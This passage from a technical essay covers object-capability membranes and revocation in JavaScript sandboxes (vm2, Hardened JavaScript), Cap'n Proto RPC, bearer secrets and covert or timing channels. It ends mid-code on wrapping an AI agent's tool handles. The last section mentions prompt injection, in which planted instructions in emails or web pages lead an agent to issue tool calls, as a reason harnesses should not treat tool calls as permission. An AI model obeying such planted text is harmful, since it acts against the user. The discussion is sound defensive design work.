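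A dozen more critical flaws followed in May, with severity scores between 9.1 and 10 out of 10. The flaws listed in The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) mostly involve crossings that are easy to forget. Several involve errors, others involve promises or prototype lookups, and one gets around the list of modules that sandboxed code may load. One defeats a patch from 2023. XmiliaH, who had reported most of the Realms shim bugs seven years earlier, found five of the twelve. Simek fixed the flaws over four releases.

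A later flaw came from a policy that allowed too much, not from a missing wrapper. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* shows that a configuration copied from vm2's own instructions let sandboxed code load a module with the host's full powers. Simek fixed the reported attack in version 3.11.7, but GitLab warns that overly broad settings remain unsafe.

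The maintainers of vm2 now expect more escapes. In the README, they recommend running completely untrusted code in separate engine instances, processes or containers. They still consider vm2 suitable for code from relatively trusted authors that needs fast, direct access to the host's objects, if users add other layers of protection.

### Lockdown, Compartments and harden

XmiliaH kept finding holes in the Realms shim after the first repairs, and Agoric stopped maintaining the library in October 2019. Warner (2019) argues in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security* that a sandbox with two sets of built-ins has to keep the powerful set away from untrusted code at every interaction. Agoric decided instead to keep only one set and make it harmless.

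The result is Hardened JavaScript, a safer subset of the language. It descends from Caja, a Google project for embedding other people's scripts in web pages, which Van Cutsem dates to 2009. Attempts to standardize Caja's central ideas as Secure ECMAScript (SES) stalled. Agoric later renamed the subset, but the library that implements it is still called SES. The library adds three things to JavaScript.

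`lockdown()` freezes the built-in objects that code can always reach, such as `Array.prototype`. After that, the line that created Bob's mailbox fails:

```js
lockdown();
Array.prototype.mailbox = folder;   // TypeError in strict mode
```

Lockdown also makes the `Function` constructor that code can reach from an ordinary object always throw an error, so following an object's constructors no longer leads to the host's powers. Libraries that add missing features to built-in objects have to run before lockdown, so an application has to trust them completely.

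`Compartment` creates an environment that has its own global object and modules but shares its frozen built-ins with all other code. (It is unrelated to Firefox's compartments.) The code inside cannot use the network, file system or clock unless the creator supplies them.

```js
const c = new Compartment({
    globals: { print: harden(console.log) },
    __options__: true     // temporary, while the interface is changing
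});

c.evaluate(`print("hello")`);
c.globalThis === globalThis;     // false
c.globalThis.JSON === JSON;      // true
```

Because Compartments share the built-ins, an array from one passes `instanceof Array` in another. The check fails on an unwrapped array from a separate realm.

`harden(x)` freezes `x` and everything reachable from it through properties and prototypes, whereas `Object.freeze(x)` freezes only `x` itself. In Van Cutsem's example, Bob can't replace the `write` method of a frozen log, but he can still change properties of the `write` function itself. `harden` prevents that too. It doesn't freeze variables that a function keeps privately, so a hardened counter can still update its count.

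LavaMoat, a tool used by the crypto wallet MetaMask, puts each of an application's third-party packages into its own Compartment. A policy file lists each package's powers. In Van Cutsem's demonstration, the policy gives the rogue module only the console, so its attempt to import the file system fails with an error.

### What a membrane gains from this

Van Cutsem lists five assumptions that have to hold before sharing references can limit authority. A membrane needs them as well.

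| Assumption | Ordinary JavaScript | Hardened JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Code cannot forge references | holds | holds |
| An object can hide its own references | holds, using private variables | holds |
| The two sides share no mutable globals | fails | holds between Compartments, unless someone gives both the same mutable object |
| Nobody can tamper with a shared object's methods | fails | holds if the author hardens the object |
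| Code starts without powerful globals | fails | holds inside a new Compartment |

Hardened JavaScript also protects the membrane's own code, which relies on built-in functions such as `Reflect.get` and the methods of weak maps. In ordinary JavaScript, untrusted code can replace these functions. Warner points out that a membrane therefore has to load first and use no built-in that anyone could have altered since. Lockdown makes this precaution unnecessary.

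A membrane could also let most frozen built-ins cross unwrapped, as it does with numbers. If `Array.prototype` crosses unwrapped, a wrapped array passes `instanceof Array` on both sides. Each Compartment's own `Function` and `eval` would still need wrappers, because they run code with access to that Compartment's globals.

However, hardening adds overhead to other parts of a membrane. Programmers harden most of the objects they share, so nearly every wrapper needs a working shadow target. If Bob calls `harden(file2)`, `harden` follows every property and prototype through the membrane, which may create a wrapper and a shadow for everything reachable from the file. Alice also has to decide whether Bob's call should freeze the real objects.

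### Revocable objects without a general membrane

Lockdown doesn't revoke anything. If Bob holds a bare reference to the folder inside a Compartment, he keeps it. But in Hardened JavaScript a small hand-written caretaker is more reliable, because nobody can tamper with it. Van Cutsem gives one for a log:

```js
function makeRevokableLog(log) {
    function revoke() { log = null; }
    const proxy = {
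        write(msg) { log.write(msg); },
        read() { return log.read(); }
    };
    return harden([proxy, revoke]);
}
```

Alice keeps `revoke` and gives Bob only the `read` function. After she calls `revoke`, the variable `log` is empty and every call to `read` throws an error. The caretaker also no longer keeps the log in memory.

Van Cutsem's `read` returns a copy of the list of messages, so Bob can't keep the list itself. But `write` accepts any value, so if Ted is allowed to write to the log, he can put a function in it. When Bob reads the log, he gets an unwrapped reference to Ted's function, and Alice can't break that connection.

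A membrane would wrap the function, but it is simpler to accept only strings, as Cassie's diode accepted only integers. Endo, the open-source project that maintains SES, has a package called `exo` for objects that restrict their arguments this way. The programmer declares which arguments each method accepts, and the package checks every call before the method runs. Such a guard keeps unwanted references out, so there is nothing to wrap or revoke later.

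This works for a log because a log only needs to carry text. The folder returns files and accepts listeners, so it still needs a membrane. Endo's demonstration plugin system combines Compartments with a protocol for calling remote objects, which suggests that Endo's developers also think plugins need more than isolation.

### Is an in-process membrane too large to get right?

The maintainers of vm2 think an airtight membrane is extremely difficult to build, because JavaScript offers so many ways to get from one object to another. Their library is strong evidence for this. It has an identity map and mapped prototypes, as a serious membrane should, and has been patched for many years, yet attackers keep finding crossings that it misses. Warner did not think the task impossible, but he judged that a general membrane would take more code than the Realms shim warranted. Like most systems, the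 shim wrapped only the interactions it was known to need. Figma's case is therefore stronger evidence against partial wrapping than against a complete membrane.

The Hardened JavaScript reply concerns the cost of each mistake. Warner went through eleven bugs in the Realms shim and asked which would still have let code escape from a single frozen realm. Eight would have been harmless. The leaked error object, for example, would have been frozen and would have led to nothing powerful. The other three would still have allowed an escape:

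- the switch left in its unsafe position
- a bug in Microsoft's Edge browser that defeated one of the shim's checks
- a way to skip the step that rejects dangerous source code

Warner's count is limited because Agoric was judging bugs it already knew about, in a design it had decided to replace, and the count can't include bugs that the new design would introduce. SES has since had at least one. OSV's *CVE 2025 32792* describes how SES exposed to third-party code the variables that a page's own scripts declare at the top level with `let`, `const` or `class`, which JavaScript doesn't store on the global object. Endo fixed this in version 1.12.0.

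Even so, the reply seems right about why vm2 is so fragile. Its proxies have to control how sandboxed code uses the objects it has been lent, and also keep that code from reaching the powers of the entire Node.js process, which any bare host object can expose. Hardened JavaScript gives the second job to lockdown and Compartments. If Alice's membrane then misses an error that contains a reference to the folder, the failure is serious, because Bob gets the real folder and Alice can't revoke it, but he doesn't get the file system.

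Lockdown cannot protect against every threat from within its own process. A documentation change proposed by Endo (2026) would list three classes of threat that no Compartment can mitigate, because several Compartments run in one JavaScript environment. Code that loops forever or uses up the memory, for example, stops every component at once. A bug in the engine could also defeat the Compartments and the membrane. Warner expected isolation to be easier to get right inside an engine, which has far more information to work with than a library does, and Firefox's wrappers have that advantage.

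How much this matters depends on the alternative. For code from strangers, a separate engine or process is probably worth the overhead, as Figma found. But most third-party packages today run with all the powers of the application that loads them, and moving hundreds of them into separate processes would be impractical. For these packages, frozen built-ins, a Compartment for each package and a few short caretakers are a large improvement, even if someone eventually finds another hole.

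## Membranes between processes and machines

Running a stranger's code in a separate process keeps it away from the host's built-in objects, but the code usually still has to use something that belongs to the host. An ordinary reference can't cross between processes because it is an address in one process's memory. Programs instead use a remote-object protocol, which turns method calls into messages and sends references in another form. Since the protocol has to replace every reference it sends, it already does much of what a membrane does.

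Cap'n Proto, a system for exchanging data and calling remote objects, includes a working membrane library. Its protocol, defined in Sandstorm Development Group (2013), is based heavily on CapTP, which connects programs written in Miller's language E.

### Export and import tables

For each connection, a process keeps an export table, which lists its own objects that the other process may call, and an import table, which lists the other process's objects that it may call. The exporting process gives each object a number that is valid only within that connection. Two more tables track calls in progress.

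Suppose Alice's process contains the folder, and Bob's code runs in another process that holds the folder as import 0.

| Message | How the message identifies the reference | What the receiving process does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob calls `open("notes.txt")` | "your export 0" | calls the real folder |
| Alice's process returns the file | "my export 1" | gives Bob a stand-in for the file |
| Bob calls `delete(file)` | "your export 1" | passes the real file to the folder |
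| Bob calls `subscribe(listener)` | "my export 0" | gives the folder a stand-in for the listener |

These are the steps of `cross`. A reference becomes a stand-in when it leaves home and the original again when it returns. If the folder returns the same file twice, Alice's process reuses the number, so Bob's process can identify it as the same file.

The message format also blocks some of the routes used to escape vm2. Each message lists its references separately from its data, so a membrane can find them all without interpreting the data. An error consists of a type and a text description, so it can't contain an object. The two processes also share no prototypes. Endo's JavaScript version of CapTP works similarly. Objects that a programmer has marked for remote use stay where they are, plain data is copied across, and the references in a message are listed separately.

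### What closing the connection leaves open

When a connection ends, both processes lose their tables for it. Calls in progress fail, and every later call to an import throws an error. Alice could therefore treat the connection as a membrane and revoke everything by closing it, but that would also cut off objects she wants Bob to keep.

Cap'n Proto lets an object issue a `SturdyRef`, a token that restores a reference on a later connection. A `SturdyRef` is data, so a membrane that wraps only references misses it. The membrane has to control the method that issues the token.

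If Alice sends Bob a reference to Carol, who is on a third machine, a simple implementation of the protocol forwards Bob's calls through Alice's process. A more complete one connects Bob's process directly to Carol's. This is faster, but closing Alice's connection to Bob then doesn't end his access to Carol.

A membrane prevents Bob's process from connecting directly to Carol because Alice sends Bob a wrapper that lives in her own process instead of a reference to Carol. The protocol also defines a request called `Join`, which finds the object behind several proxies and connects to it directly. Sandstorm Development Group intends `Join` only for proxies that aren't meant to hide anything, so a membrane must not pass it on.

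On Unix, a process can attach a file descriptor to a reference, and the receiver can then read the open file through the operating system. Those reads bypass the membrane's wrappers, so the membrane has to remove the descriptor if Alice wants to be able to revoke access to the file.

### Cap'n Proto's policy hooks

Sandstorm Development Group's *membrane.h* (2015) declares a function, `membrane`, that takes a reference and a policy and returns a wrapped reference. The library then wraps each reference that crosses the membrane and unwraps it if it comes back. It treats two membranes with the same policy object as one, so Alice can wrap a folder and a printer separately and still pass files between them without wrapping the files twice.

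The policy has two hooks. `inboundCall` runs when someone outside calls an object inside, and `outboundCall` runs for calls in the other direction. Each receives the number of the interface, the number of the method and the target, and has three options:

- It can return null. The call goes ahead, and the library wraps the references in the arguments and the result.
- It can throw an exception, and the call fails.
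- It can return a different object, which then receives the call in place of the target.

The hooks don't receive the arguments, so a rule such as "Bob may delete only his own files" needs a substitute object, which reads the arguments, checks them, and forwards the call if they are acceptable. The library treats this object as outside the membrane and wraps nothing for it, so its programmer has to copy the arguments and results across with the functions `copyIntoMembrane` and `copyOutOfMembrane`.

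Returning `target` to let the call through is an easy and serious mistake. It sends the call directly to the inner object, and the membrane does not wrap any references exchanged in that call.

The Haskell version of the library uses a single policy function for both directions. According to Hackage, the Haskell package repository, the function receives a record of the call, including its direction. The *Capnp.Rpc.Revoke* module builds revocation on top of this. Its `makeRevocable` returns a wrapped reference and a `revoke` action, much like Miller's `makeMembrane`.

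Sandstorm Development Group also warns about a side effect of unwrapping. If Bob gets a file from the folder and passes it to another object on Alice's side, that object receives the real file and keeps it even after Alice revokes Bob's access to both. The library's developers think this behaviour suits most applications, because interfaces often depend on recognising an object that comes back.

### Calls on promises

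A call to another machine can take a long time, so Cap'n Proto returns a promise immediately, and the caller can call methods on the promise before the result arrives. As Cap'n Proto's *RPC Protocol* explains, Bob can send the request to open a file in the folder together with the request for that file's text. This is called promise pipelining, and it saves a round trip.

Calling a method on a promise before it resolves complicates the membrane's policy because nobody knows yet which side the result will be on. Suppose the folder has a method that returns Bob's own listener. If Bob calls the listener through the promise, his call enters the membrane and then leaves it again, so the hooks for both directions run. If he waits for the promise to resolve, the membrane unwraps the listener, and his call never crosses the boundary.

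Sandstorm Development Group therefore strongly recommends that both hooks allow exactly the same calls. An allowed call then works whether Bob makes it before or after the promise resolves. But some useful policies apply in only one direction, such as read-only access that still lets the folder fill Bob's buffer. The inconsistency seems tolerable in that case, since at worst Bob can't write to his own object until the promise resolves.

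### Calls in flight at revocation

Later versions of the C++ library have another hook, `onRevoked`, which returns a promise. When that promise fails, the library revokes the membrane.

Diago (2020), in *Object capabilities and disposal when trying to log out users from a server*, asked how the administrator of a game server could log everyone out. Kenton Varda, Cap'n Proto's main developer, suggested using one policy for all users. The server wraps only the service object it gives each user at login. To log everyone out, it makes the policy's promise fail, then creates a new promise for later logins.

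In Varda's recipe, clients see the revocation as a lost connection. The protocol's definition recommends that a client respond to this error by restoring its saved references and starting again, and notes that servers often revoke references just to make clients do so. This works for a logout, but if Alice wants to keep Bob out for good, she also has to stop him from logging in again or restoring a saved reference.

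The promise also delays revocation, which takes effect only when the program handles the promise's failure. Reeve (2023), in *Correctly revoking capabilities holding onto resources*, reported intermittent crashes in a program that revoked a membrane and destroyed the objects behind it. Calls that clients had made before the revocation were still running, and they read already freed memory. Varda confirmed that other queued work can run before revocation takes effect, and that the library doesn't guarantee when revocation is complete. Murray found the same gap in his model of a concurrent membrane.

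Varda proposed adding an object that cancels all outstanding calls immediately. Reeve's draft had another problem. In the existing library, each wrapper is notified of the revocation and permanently replaces its target with a broken reference. In the draft, wrappers could only check whether the policy had been revoked, so if a later check showed that it had not, every old wrapper would work again, as with Miller's reopenable gate. Varda's solution was to have the cancellation notify each wrapper so that it could disable itself permanently.

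Immediate cancellation helps only within one process. If the folder has passed Bob's request to a storage server, Alice's process can send the server a `Finish` message, which means that the result is no longer needed, but the protocol doesn't require the server to stop. *Allow request cancellation for wrapped C++ methods*, a proposed change to a C++ library that uses Cap'n Proto, notes that the server runs an abandoned call to completion unless the server's programmer has marked the method as cancellable. Alice should therefore assume that any call another machine has received will finish, and the call may have started work that continues after it finishes.

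### What cryptography cannot enforce

Miller's rules for how access spreads assume a platform that everyone relies on, such as a language runtime or an operating system. Two machines whose owners don't trust each other have no such platform, and only cryptography can protect the references between them. Cryptography can stop outsiders from reading or forging messages, but Alice can't use it to find out what software Bob's machine runs or who else it communicates with.

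Cassie's diode, which passes only integers from Q to Bond, no longer stops Q from giving Bond permissions if Q, Bond and Cassie are three machines on the internet. Cassie can then tell Q from Bond only by the secrets they know, such as private keys. A private key is a number, so Q can send his through the diode, and Bond can then do everything Q can. Miller concludes that no channel for bits between such machines can be prevented from carrying permissions.

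Bob can give Ted his keys, or keep them and forward Ted's requests. Miller describes the Client Utility, a system in which a reference is valid only on the channel it arrived on. If Alice can identify Bob's channel by something other than a secret, such as a physical wire, Ted can't use the reference just by learning its bits. But Bob can still relay Ted's requests, because they reach Alice over Bob's wire.

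Hardware that proves which software a machine is running could rule this out, if the software won't relay and Alice trusts the hardware. Miller objects that machines relying on each other's proofs are logically a single platform again, and a failure in any of them can compromise the rest.

Relaying weakens revocation less than it weakens confinement. Whether Ted has Bob's keys or goes through Bob, his requests arrive at the wrapper that Alice gave Bob, so closing the gate cuts off both Bob and Ted. But Alice can't enforce a rule that only Bob may use the folder.

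### When the revoker is unreachable

If Alice, Bob and Carol are on separate machines, Alice has to choose where to put the caretaker or membrane that controls Bob's access to Carol.

| Location of the switch | Route of Bob's calls | If Alice's machine loses contact |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's machine | through Alice's machine | Bob's calls fail |
| Carol's machine | directly to Carol | Bob's calls continue, unless the gate closes itself |

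Miller puts the gate on Alice's machine by default, so that she can be confident of revoking access. Carol's machine is a reasonable alternative, because Alice already relies on it to keep strangers away from Carol. But the message that closes the gate then has to cross the network and may never arrive. Most lost messages are harmless to security, because a request that never arrives grants nobody anything, but a lost revocation leaves Bob with access that Alice has tried to take away.

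Miller's remedy is a dead man's switch. The gate on Carol's machine closes itself when Carol's machine decides that it has lost contact with Alice's:

```
function onLostContact():      // Carol's machine runs this after the timeout
    gate.disable()
```

If the timeout is 60 seconds and Alice tries to revoke access after the link has failed, Bob keeps his access for at most 60 more seconds, because the timeout has already started. In Cap'n Proto, Carol's process releases everything it exported to Alice when their connection ends, so a programmer could get the same effect by making the gate close once nothing refers to it.

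However, Bob also loses access whenever the link between Alice and Carol fails for longer than the timeout, even if Alice did not intend to revoke anything. A shorter timeout limits unwanted access more tightly but makes these interruptions more frequent.

The choice between failing closed and continuing should depend partly on who could cause the failure. If the gate stays open when Alice disconnects, Bob has a reason to attack her connection just before she revokes his access. If it closes, anyone who wants to disrupt Bob's work can attack the same connection. Closing is probably better for payments or deletions, since an interruption usually does less harm than an irreversible action. Continuing may be safer for a monitoring system that has to keep reading a sensor. A membrane on Carol's machine could also allow reads and refuse writes until Alice returns.

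When the network recovers, the gate shouldn't reopen by itself, because Alice may have tried to close it during the failure. In Miller's design, she re-establishes her own access to the gate and then decides whether to restore Bob's.

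## Authority that leaves as data, and side channels

The membranes described so far wrap references and let data through. According to a comment in Miller's code, data "provides only irrevocable knowledge", so wrapping it isn't worth the trouble. That is true of most data. But even a membrane that wraps every reference correctly can let through strings that work as keys, and can fail to stop programs from signaling to each other without exchanging any value.

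### What Bob has already read

Suppose Bob reads a file's text through `file2` and keeps a copy. Once Alice closes the gate, `file2.read()` throws an error and Bob can't see later changes to the file. But he still has the old text and can send it to anyone.

Wrapping the text wouldn't help, even in a language that allowed it. The wrapper would have to return facts about the text, such as its first letter, and Bob could rebuild the text from them. Alice can only limit in advance what he learns. For example, she can lend him a method that returns the total of the unpaid invoices instead of one that returns the invoices.

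A private key is also just data, but it is an awkward case, because knowing it lets Bob do things as well.

### Strings that work as keys

A bearer secret is a string that gives access to whoever knows it, such as a password, an API key (which a program sends to an online service to identify itself) or a web address too long and random to guess. Suppose the files in Alice's folder have a method that creates a link for sharing:

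```js
const [folder2, gate] = makeMembrane(folder);

// in Bob's code
const file2 = folder2.open("notes.txt");
const link = file2.shareLink();    // a long random web address

// in Alice's code, later
gate.disable();

// in Bob's code, after that
file2.read();         // throws an error
await fetch(link);    // still downloads the file
```

The membrane works as designed. It wraps the file, and it passes the link through because the link is a string. But the web server gives the file to anyone who requests the link, and Bob can reach the server without going through the membrane.

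How useful a string is to Bob therefore depends on what mechanism turns it into access and whether he can still reach that mechanism after revocation.

| String that Bob keeps | What turns it into access | After Alice closes the gate |
|---|---|---|
| `"notes.txt"` | `folder2.open`, through the membrane | useless |
| the file's full path | the operating system, if Bob's program may open any of Alice's files | opens the file |
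| an API key | the online service | works until the service cancels it |
| a sharing link | the web server | works until the server withdraws it |

The full path is dangerous, though it isn't secret, because of ambient authority, the power that `cp` depends on when it opens files by name. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which on an ordinary operating system could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules.

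Programmers sometimes turn references into strings on purpose. In Miller's language E, an object that holds a reference to Carol can ask for a string that encodes it, if it has the authority to do so. The string contains a fingerprint of the public key of the process where Carol lives, a list of network locations where that process might be, and a large random number that stands for Carol. Miller calls this number a Swiss number, after the popular idea of Swiss bank accounts. Someone can read the string out over the phone, and a program at the other end can turn it back into a working reference. Turning it back requires a separate authority, which a programmer can withhold from Bob. Bob then can't use the string unless he can get it to someone who has that authority.

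Miller's later essay *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity* states the principle that integrity should never depend on confidentiality. Integrity means that nothing bad happens, for instance that Bob can't steal Alice's money. Confidentiality means that Bob can't find out how much she has. JavaScript references follow the principle, because code can't forge one even if it knows exactly how the engine lays out objects in memory. Bearer secrets break it, because anyone who learns the string can use whatever it protects.

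Miller cites Ethereum as evidence that the principle is practical. Ethereum is a public blockchain whose programs can't keep secrets but still have strong integrity. However, its users control their accounts with private keys, which they must keep secret. Alice can follow the principle within one program, but her program will probably need a few secrets to identify itself to services on other machines.

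### Three repairs

The most thorough repair is to keep the string on the inside and give Bob an object that uses it.

```js
function makeMailer(key) {
    return {
        send(to, text) { mailServer.post(key, { to, text }); }
    };
}
```

Bob gets a mailer wrapper that stops working when Alice closes the gate, and he never sees the key. But if `send` also let Bob choose the server, he could choose his own and read the key from the request. If `send` returned the server's reply, an error message might repeat the key.

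This repair takes programming effort, because someone has to write a method for every operation Bob needs, and existing libraries that expect a key won't work unchanged. Alice's side also has to stay running and relay all of Bob's requests.

Alternatively, the membrane can rewrite strings, replacing each key with a placeholder on the way out and restoring the key on the way in, much as it wraps and unwraps objects.

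```js
const keyFor = new Map();    // placeholder -> real key

function outgoing(text) {
    for (const [placeholder, key] of keyFor)
        text = text.split(key).join(placeholder);
    return text;
}

function incoming(text) {
    for (const [placeholder, key] of keyFor)
        text = text.split(placeholder).join(key);
    return text;
}
```

Bob's code can then keep passing a "key" to the mail library on the inside. But the membrane recognises a key only in its exact form. If any method on the inside returns part of its argument, Bob can pass it the placeholder and get back the first half of the real key, which `outgoing` won't recognise, and then ask for the second half. A method that changes the key's encoding would leak it too. The membrane can also remove text that isn't secret. If a password is `summer`, that word would disappear from ordinary sentences.

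It is safer to rewrite only the results and arguments of the few methods that handle keys, as Salesforce does for cookies, than to search every string that crosses the membrane. Where the system allows it, it is better to issue a string that leads to Alice's wrapper. In E, that would mean encoding a reference to `carol2` instead of Carol, so that closing the gate also disables the string.

The remaining repair is to make the resource refuse direct use. Alice can get a separate key for Bob and cancel it when she revokes his access:

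```js
gate.disable();
mailServer.cancel(keyForBob);
```

This works even if Bob has given the key to Ted, but the mail server has to support it and check every request against its current list of keys. If Bob and Ted share one key, cancelling it cuts off both. If the server is unreachable, the key stays valid until it expires, so Alice has to choose a timeout, as she does with a gate on Carol's machine. Refusing direct use of file paths means running Bob's code where it can't open files by name, for example in a Compartment without the file system module.

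If Alice designs the interface, keeping the string inside is probably best. Once a string gets out, only the resource can invalidate it, so a program that revokes a membrane should also cancel any keys that crossed it.

### Signals that use no reference

Even without a useful string, Bob's code may be able to pass on what it has learned. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Leaks are worse than wrong answers in one respect, which is that they usually leave the customer with no evidence.

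Some of Lampson's leaks are obvious. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. Others use features that seem harmless. The service can encode a few bits in the amount of its bill. It can also use file locks, even if it may only read files. Suppose the system refuses to open a file that is already open. A program can then represent 1 by holding a file open and 0 by closing it, and another program can read this bit by trying to open the file. Three such files, called `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`, are enough for a reliable channel:

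1. The service sets `data` to the bit it wants to send, then sets `sendclock` to 1.
2. The owner's program sees `sendclock` change, reads `data`, and sets `receiveclock` to 1.
3. The service sees that the bit has arrived and sets `sendclock` back to 0.
4. The owner's program sets `receiveclock` back to 0, and the service can send the next bit.

A membrane around the file system could prevent this by refusing to open files that the owner can also use. It couldn't prevent Lampson's last example, in which the service varies how heavily it uses the disk or the processor, and the owner's program detects the machine slowing down. Lampson calls this a covert channel, meaning one not intended for passing information. Later writers usually count the file locks as covert too. Other programs' activity adds noise, but the service can encode its message to get through reliably, however small its effect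 on the machine.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would prevent most of these leaks, but Lampson considers it impractical. He proposes instead that the customer should determine everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels. The customer states the price, as on a purchase order, and the service can refuse the job. The operating system has to make the service's visible behaviour in the covert channels match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk reads.

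According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson found that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, whereas closing the other channels carried only a small one. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to limit how fast a covert channel can carry information. At one bit per second, a megabyte of documents would take about three months to leak, but a 128-bit key would take about two minutes, so a limit that protects documents may not protect a bearer secret.

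### Why integrity is easier than secrecy

In his essay, Miller calls a channel overt if it conveys information according to the language's specification, as when one object assigns a variable that another reads. Non-overt channels depend on how a particular engine or processor behaves, most often on how long an operation takes. Miller calls these covert channels if the sender means to leak information, and side channels if the leak is accidental.

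A password check shows how a side channel gets through a membrane. Suppose Bob may call this function through a wrapper:

```js
function check(guess) {
    for (let i = 0; i < secret.length; i++) {
        if (guess[i] !== secret[i]) return false;
    }
    return true;
}
```

Only `true` or `false` crosses the boundary. But the function runs slightly longer when the first character is right, so Bob can time his guesses and find the password one character at a time. If the password has eight characters, each with 36 possible values, there are about 2.8 trillion passwords, but Bob needs at most 288 different guesses. He may have to repeat each one to average out the noise. The fix is to change the function, not the membrane, so that it compares every character before answering.

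Side channels don't undermine the argument that no bare reference crosses a membrane. Bob can learn something from how long the folder takes, but he can't use timing to make a correctly written folder do anything, because a correct program acts only on information it receives through overt channels. Miller concludes that one can ignore non-overt channels when reasoning about integrity. Ignoring them when reasoning about confidentiality is unsound, because information can leak through them. He accordingly limits his thesis's claims to overt effects, and near-membrane promises only integrity in its README.

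The most serious known side channels are in the processor. To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early. Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, make the processor guess wrongly and read memory that should be off limits to the program. The processor discards the result, but the read changes which data is in its fast cache memory. The attacker then measures how quickly certain data loads and infers the secret one bit at a time. The attacker never holds a reference to the secret, so the membrane has no reference to wrap. Miller notes that Spectre leaks more within a process, where membranes operate, than between processes.

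### Withholding clocks

A program that can't measure time can't read a timing channel. New Compartments in Hardened JavaScript therefore have no `Date.now()` or `Math.random()` by default. If Bob's code runs in such a Compartment and has no other source of changing information from outside, it can't read these signals, whether the sender leaks on purpose or by accident. It can still learn fixed facts, such as the engine version.

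Miller thinks this suits the many packages that take an input, compute an answer and stop, such as parsers and linear algebra libraries. It doesn't suit programs that deal with users or networks, because anything that changes at a known rate can serve as a clock. A membrane may accidentally provide a clock too. If Bob can write to `file2` and then read its modification date, he gets the current time as a number, which crosses the membrane unwrapped.

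Cloudflare has tried to withhold clocks from programs that do use the network. Its Workers service runs many customers' JavaScript on shared infrastructure. According to Cloudflare's *Performance and timers*, the clock advances only after a program communicates with something outside itself:

```js
const start = Date.now();
doExpensiveWork();
const end = Date.now();    // the same value as start
```

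Workers can't use several threads either, because a thread that counts continuously makes a good clock. Cloudflare's *security model* argues that other platforms can't add such restrictions later. After Spectre was disclosed, for example, browser makers made clocks less precise and temporarily disabled shared memory between threads, but they couldn't take clocks away from existing pages.

Even so, researchers carried out a Spectre attack on Workers in 2026. Cloudflare explains that the attacker needs a remote timer, one outside the frozen environment. The slides on Lipner's paper raise a similar doubt about giving each program its own virtual time, since users also have a sense of time outside the system.

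eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* reports that the attack targeted a JSON Web Token, a string that a program presents to a server as proof of its rights. An attacker who reads the token can use it until it expires or the server rejects it, so the loss of secrecy also compromises integrity. Cloudflare already moved suspicious programs into separate processes, and now also treats long-running programs and those that communicate heavily as possible threats. Cloudflare also uses a processor feature that locks each program's memory with a key. This blocks the attack the researchers demonstrated, but Cloudflare doesn't claim to have eliminated the risk.

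### Denial of service

Bob can also do harm without learning anything or holding any reference:

```js
while (true) {}
```

If Bob's code shares a thread with Alice's, an infinite loop in his code stops hers from ever running again. She can't revoke his access, because `gate.disable()` has to run on the same thread. Limiting the number of calls doesn't help, since the loop doesn't need to make any. Bob can also use up the memory, and the membrane may make this easier by creating a wrapper and a shadow target for each new object he sends across.

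In his thesis, Miller accepts this weakness within a single process. E's objects are meant to provide what he calls defensive consistency. A misbehaving client may stop an object from serving others, but can't make it serve them incorrectly. He argues that attackers often gain more from corrupting a system than from stopping it, and that people notice when a system stops but may not notice when it is corrupted. This seems reasonable for a document editor, but not for an alarm system, where an attacker may only want to stop the program. Miller says that E is the wrong choice for systems that must keep running even at the expense of some inconsistency.

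According to Miller's essay, the smallest unit that can protect itself from an endless loop is a thread of control that shares no memory with others, such as a separate process or a browser's web worker. Alice can terminate Bob's worker from outside, whatever his code is doing. But Bob's calls then become messages whose answers he has to wait for, so the membrane has to work more like Cap'n Proto's than Miller's. Bob can still flood Alice with requests, a problem Miller leaves to future research in his thesis. He suggests giving each client a separate intermediate process that guards the shared one.

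Miller's essay cites an estimate from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, that third-party packages make up 97% of the code in an average JavaScript application. Running each package in its own process therefore remains impractical, but an application could run a group of packages in one worker that it can terminate, and use Compartments and membranes to separate the packages inside it.

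## Wrapping an AI agent session's tool handles

So far, Bob has been code that can hold references. Suppose instead that Bob is a language model working as an agent, meaning it uses tools in a loop until it finishes a task. The model outputs only text, so it can't hold a reference to Alice's folder or call the folder's methods. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, sends it a prompt, looks for tool calls in its output and carries them out.

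Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, a proposal that one author published as an Internet-Draft, reduces the usual harness to a short loop. In JavaScript it would be:

```js
for (const call of output.toolCalls) {
    const result = tools[call.name](call.input);
    addToPrompt(call.id, result);
}
```

Nothing happens outside the model until the second line runs. Das argues that a harness should therefore never treat a tool call as permission to act. The model may have produced the call by mistake or because of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads.

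Many tools take names as input. If the model asks to read `notes.txt` and the harness opens any path that the user could open, the harness relies on ambient authority, as `cp` does. The harness can't pass an open file to the model the way the shell passes one to `cat`. But it can keep the real references in a table on its own side and send the model an identifier, called a tool handle, that works only with that table. Cap'n Proto does the same for a process at the other end of a connection.

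### One table and one switch

A session's membrane then consists of a table of handles, a switch, and two functions that translate between objects and handles:

```js
function makeSession(name, parent) {
    let enabled = true;
    const objectFor = new Map();    // handle -> object
    const handleFor = new Map();    // object -> handle

    function isOpen() {
        return enabled && (!parent || parent.isOpen());
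    }
    function toModel(x) {
        if (Array.isArray(x)) return x.map(toModel);
        if (isData(x)) return x;
        if (!handleFor.has(x)) {
            const handle = name + (handleFor.size + 1);
            handleFor.set(x, handle);
            objectFor.set(handle, x);
        }
        return { handle: handleFor.get(x), about: describe(x) };
    }
    function fromModel(x) {
        if (Array.isArray(x)) return x.map(fromModel);
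        if (isData(x)) return x;
        if (!objectFor.has(x.handle)) throw new Error("unknown handle");
        return objectFor.get(x.handle);
    }
    function call(target, method, args) {
        if (!isOpen()) throw new Error("session closed");
        const object = fromModel(target);
        if (!methodsOf(object).includes(method)) throw new Error("no such method");
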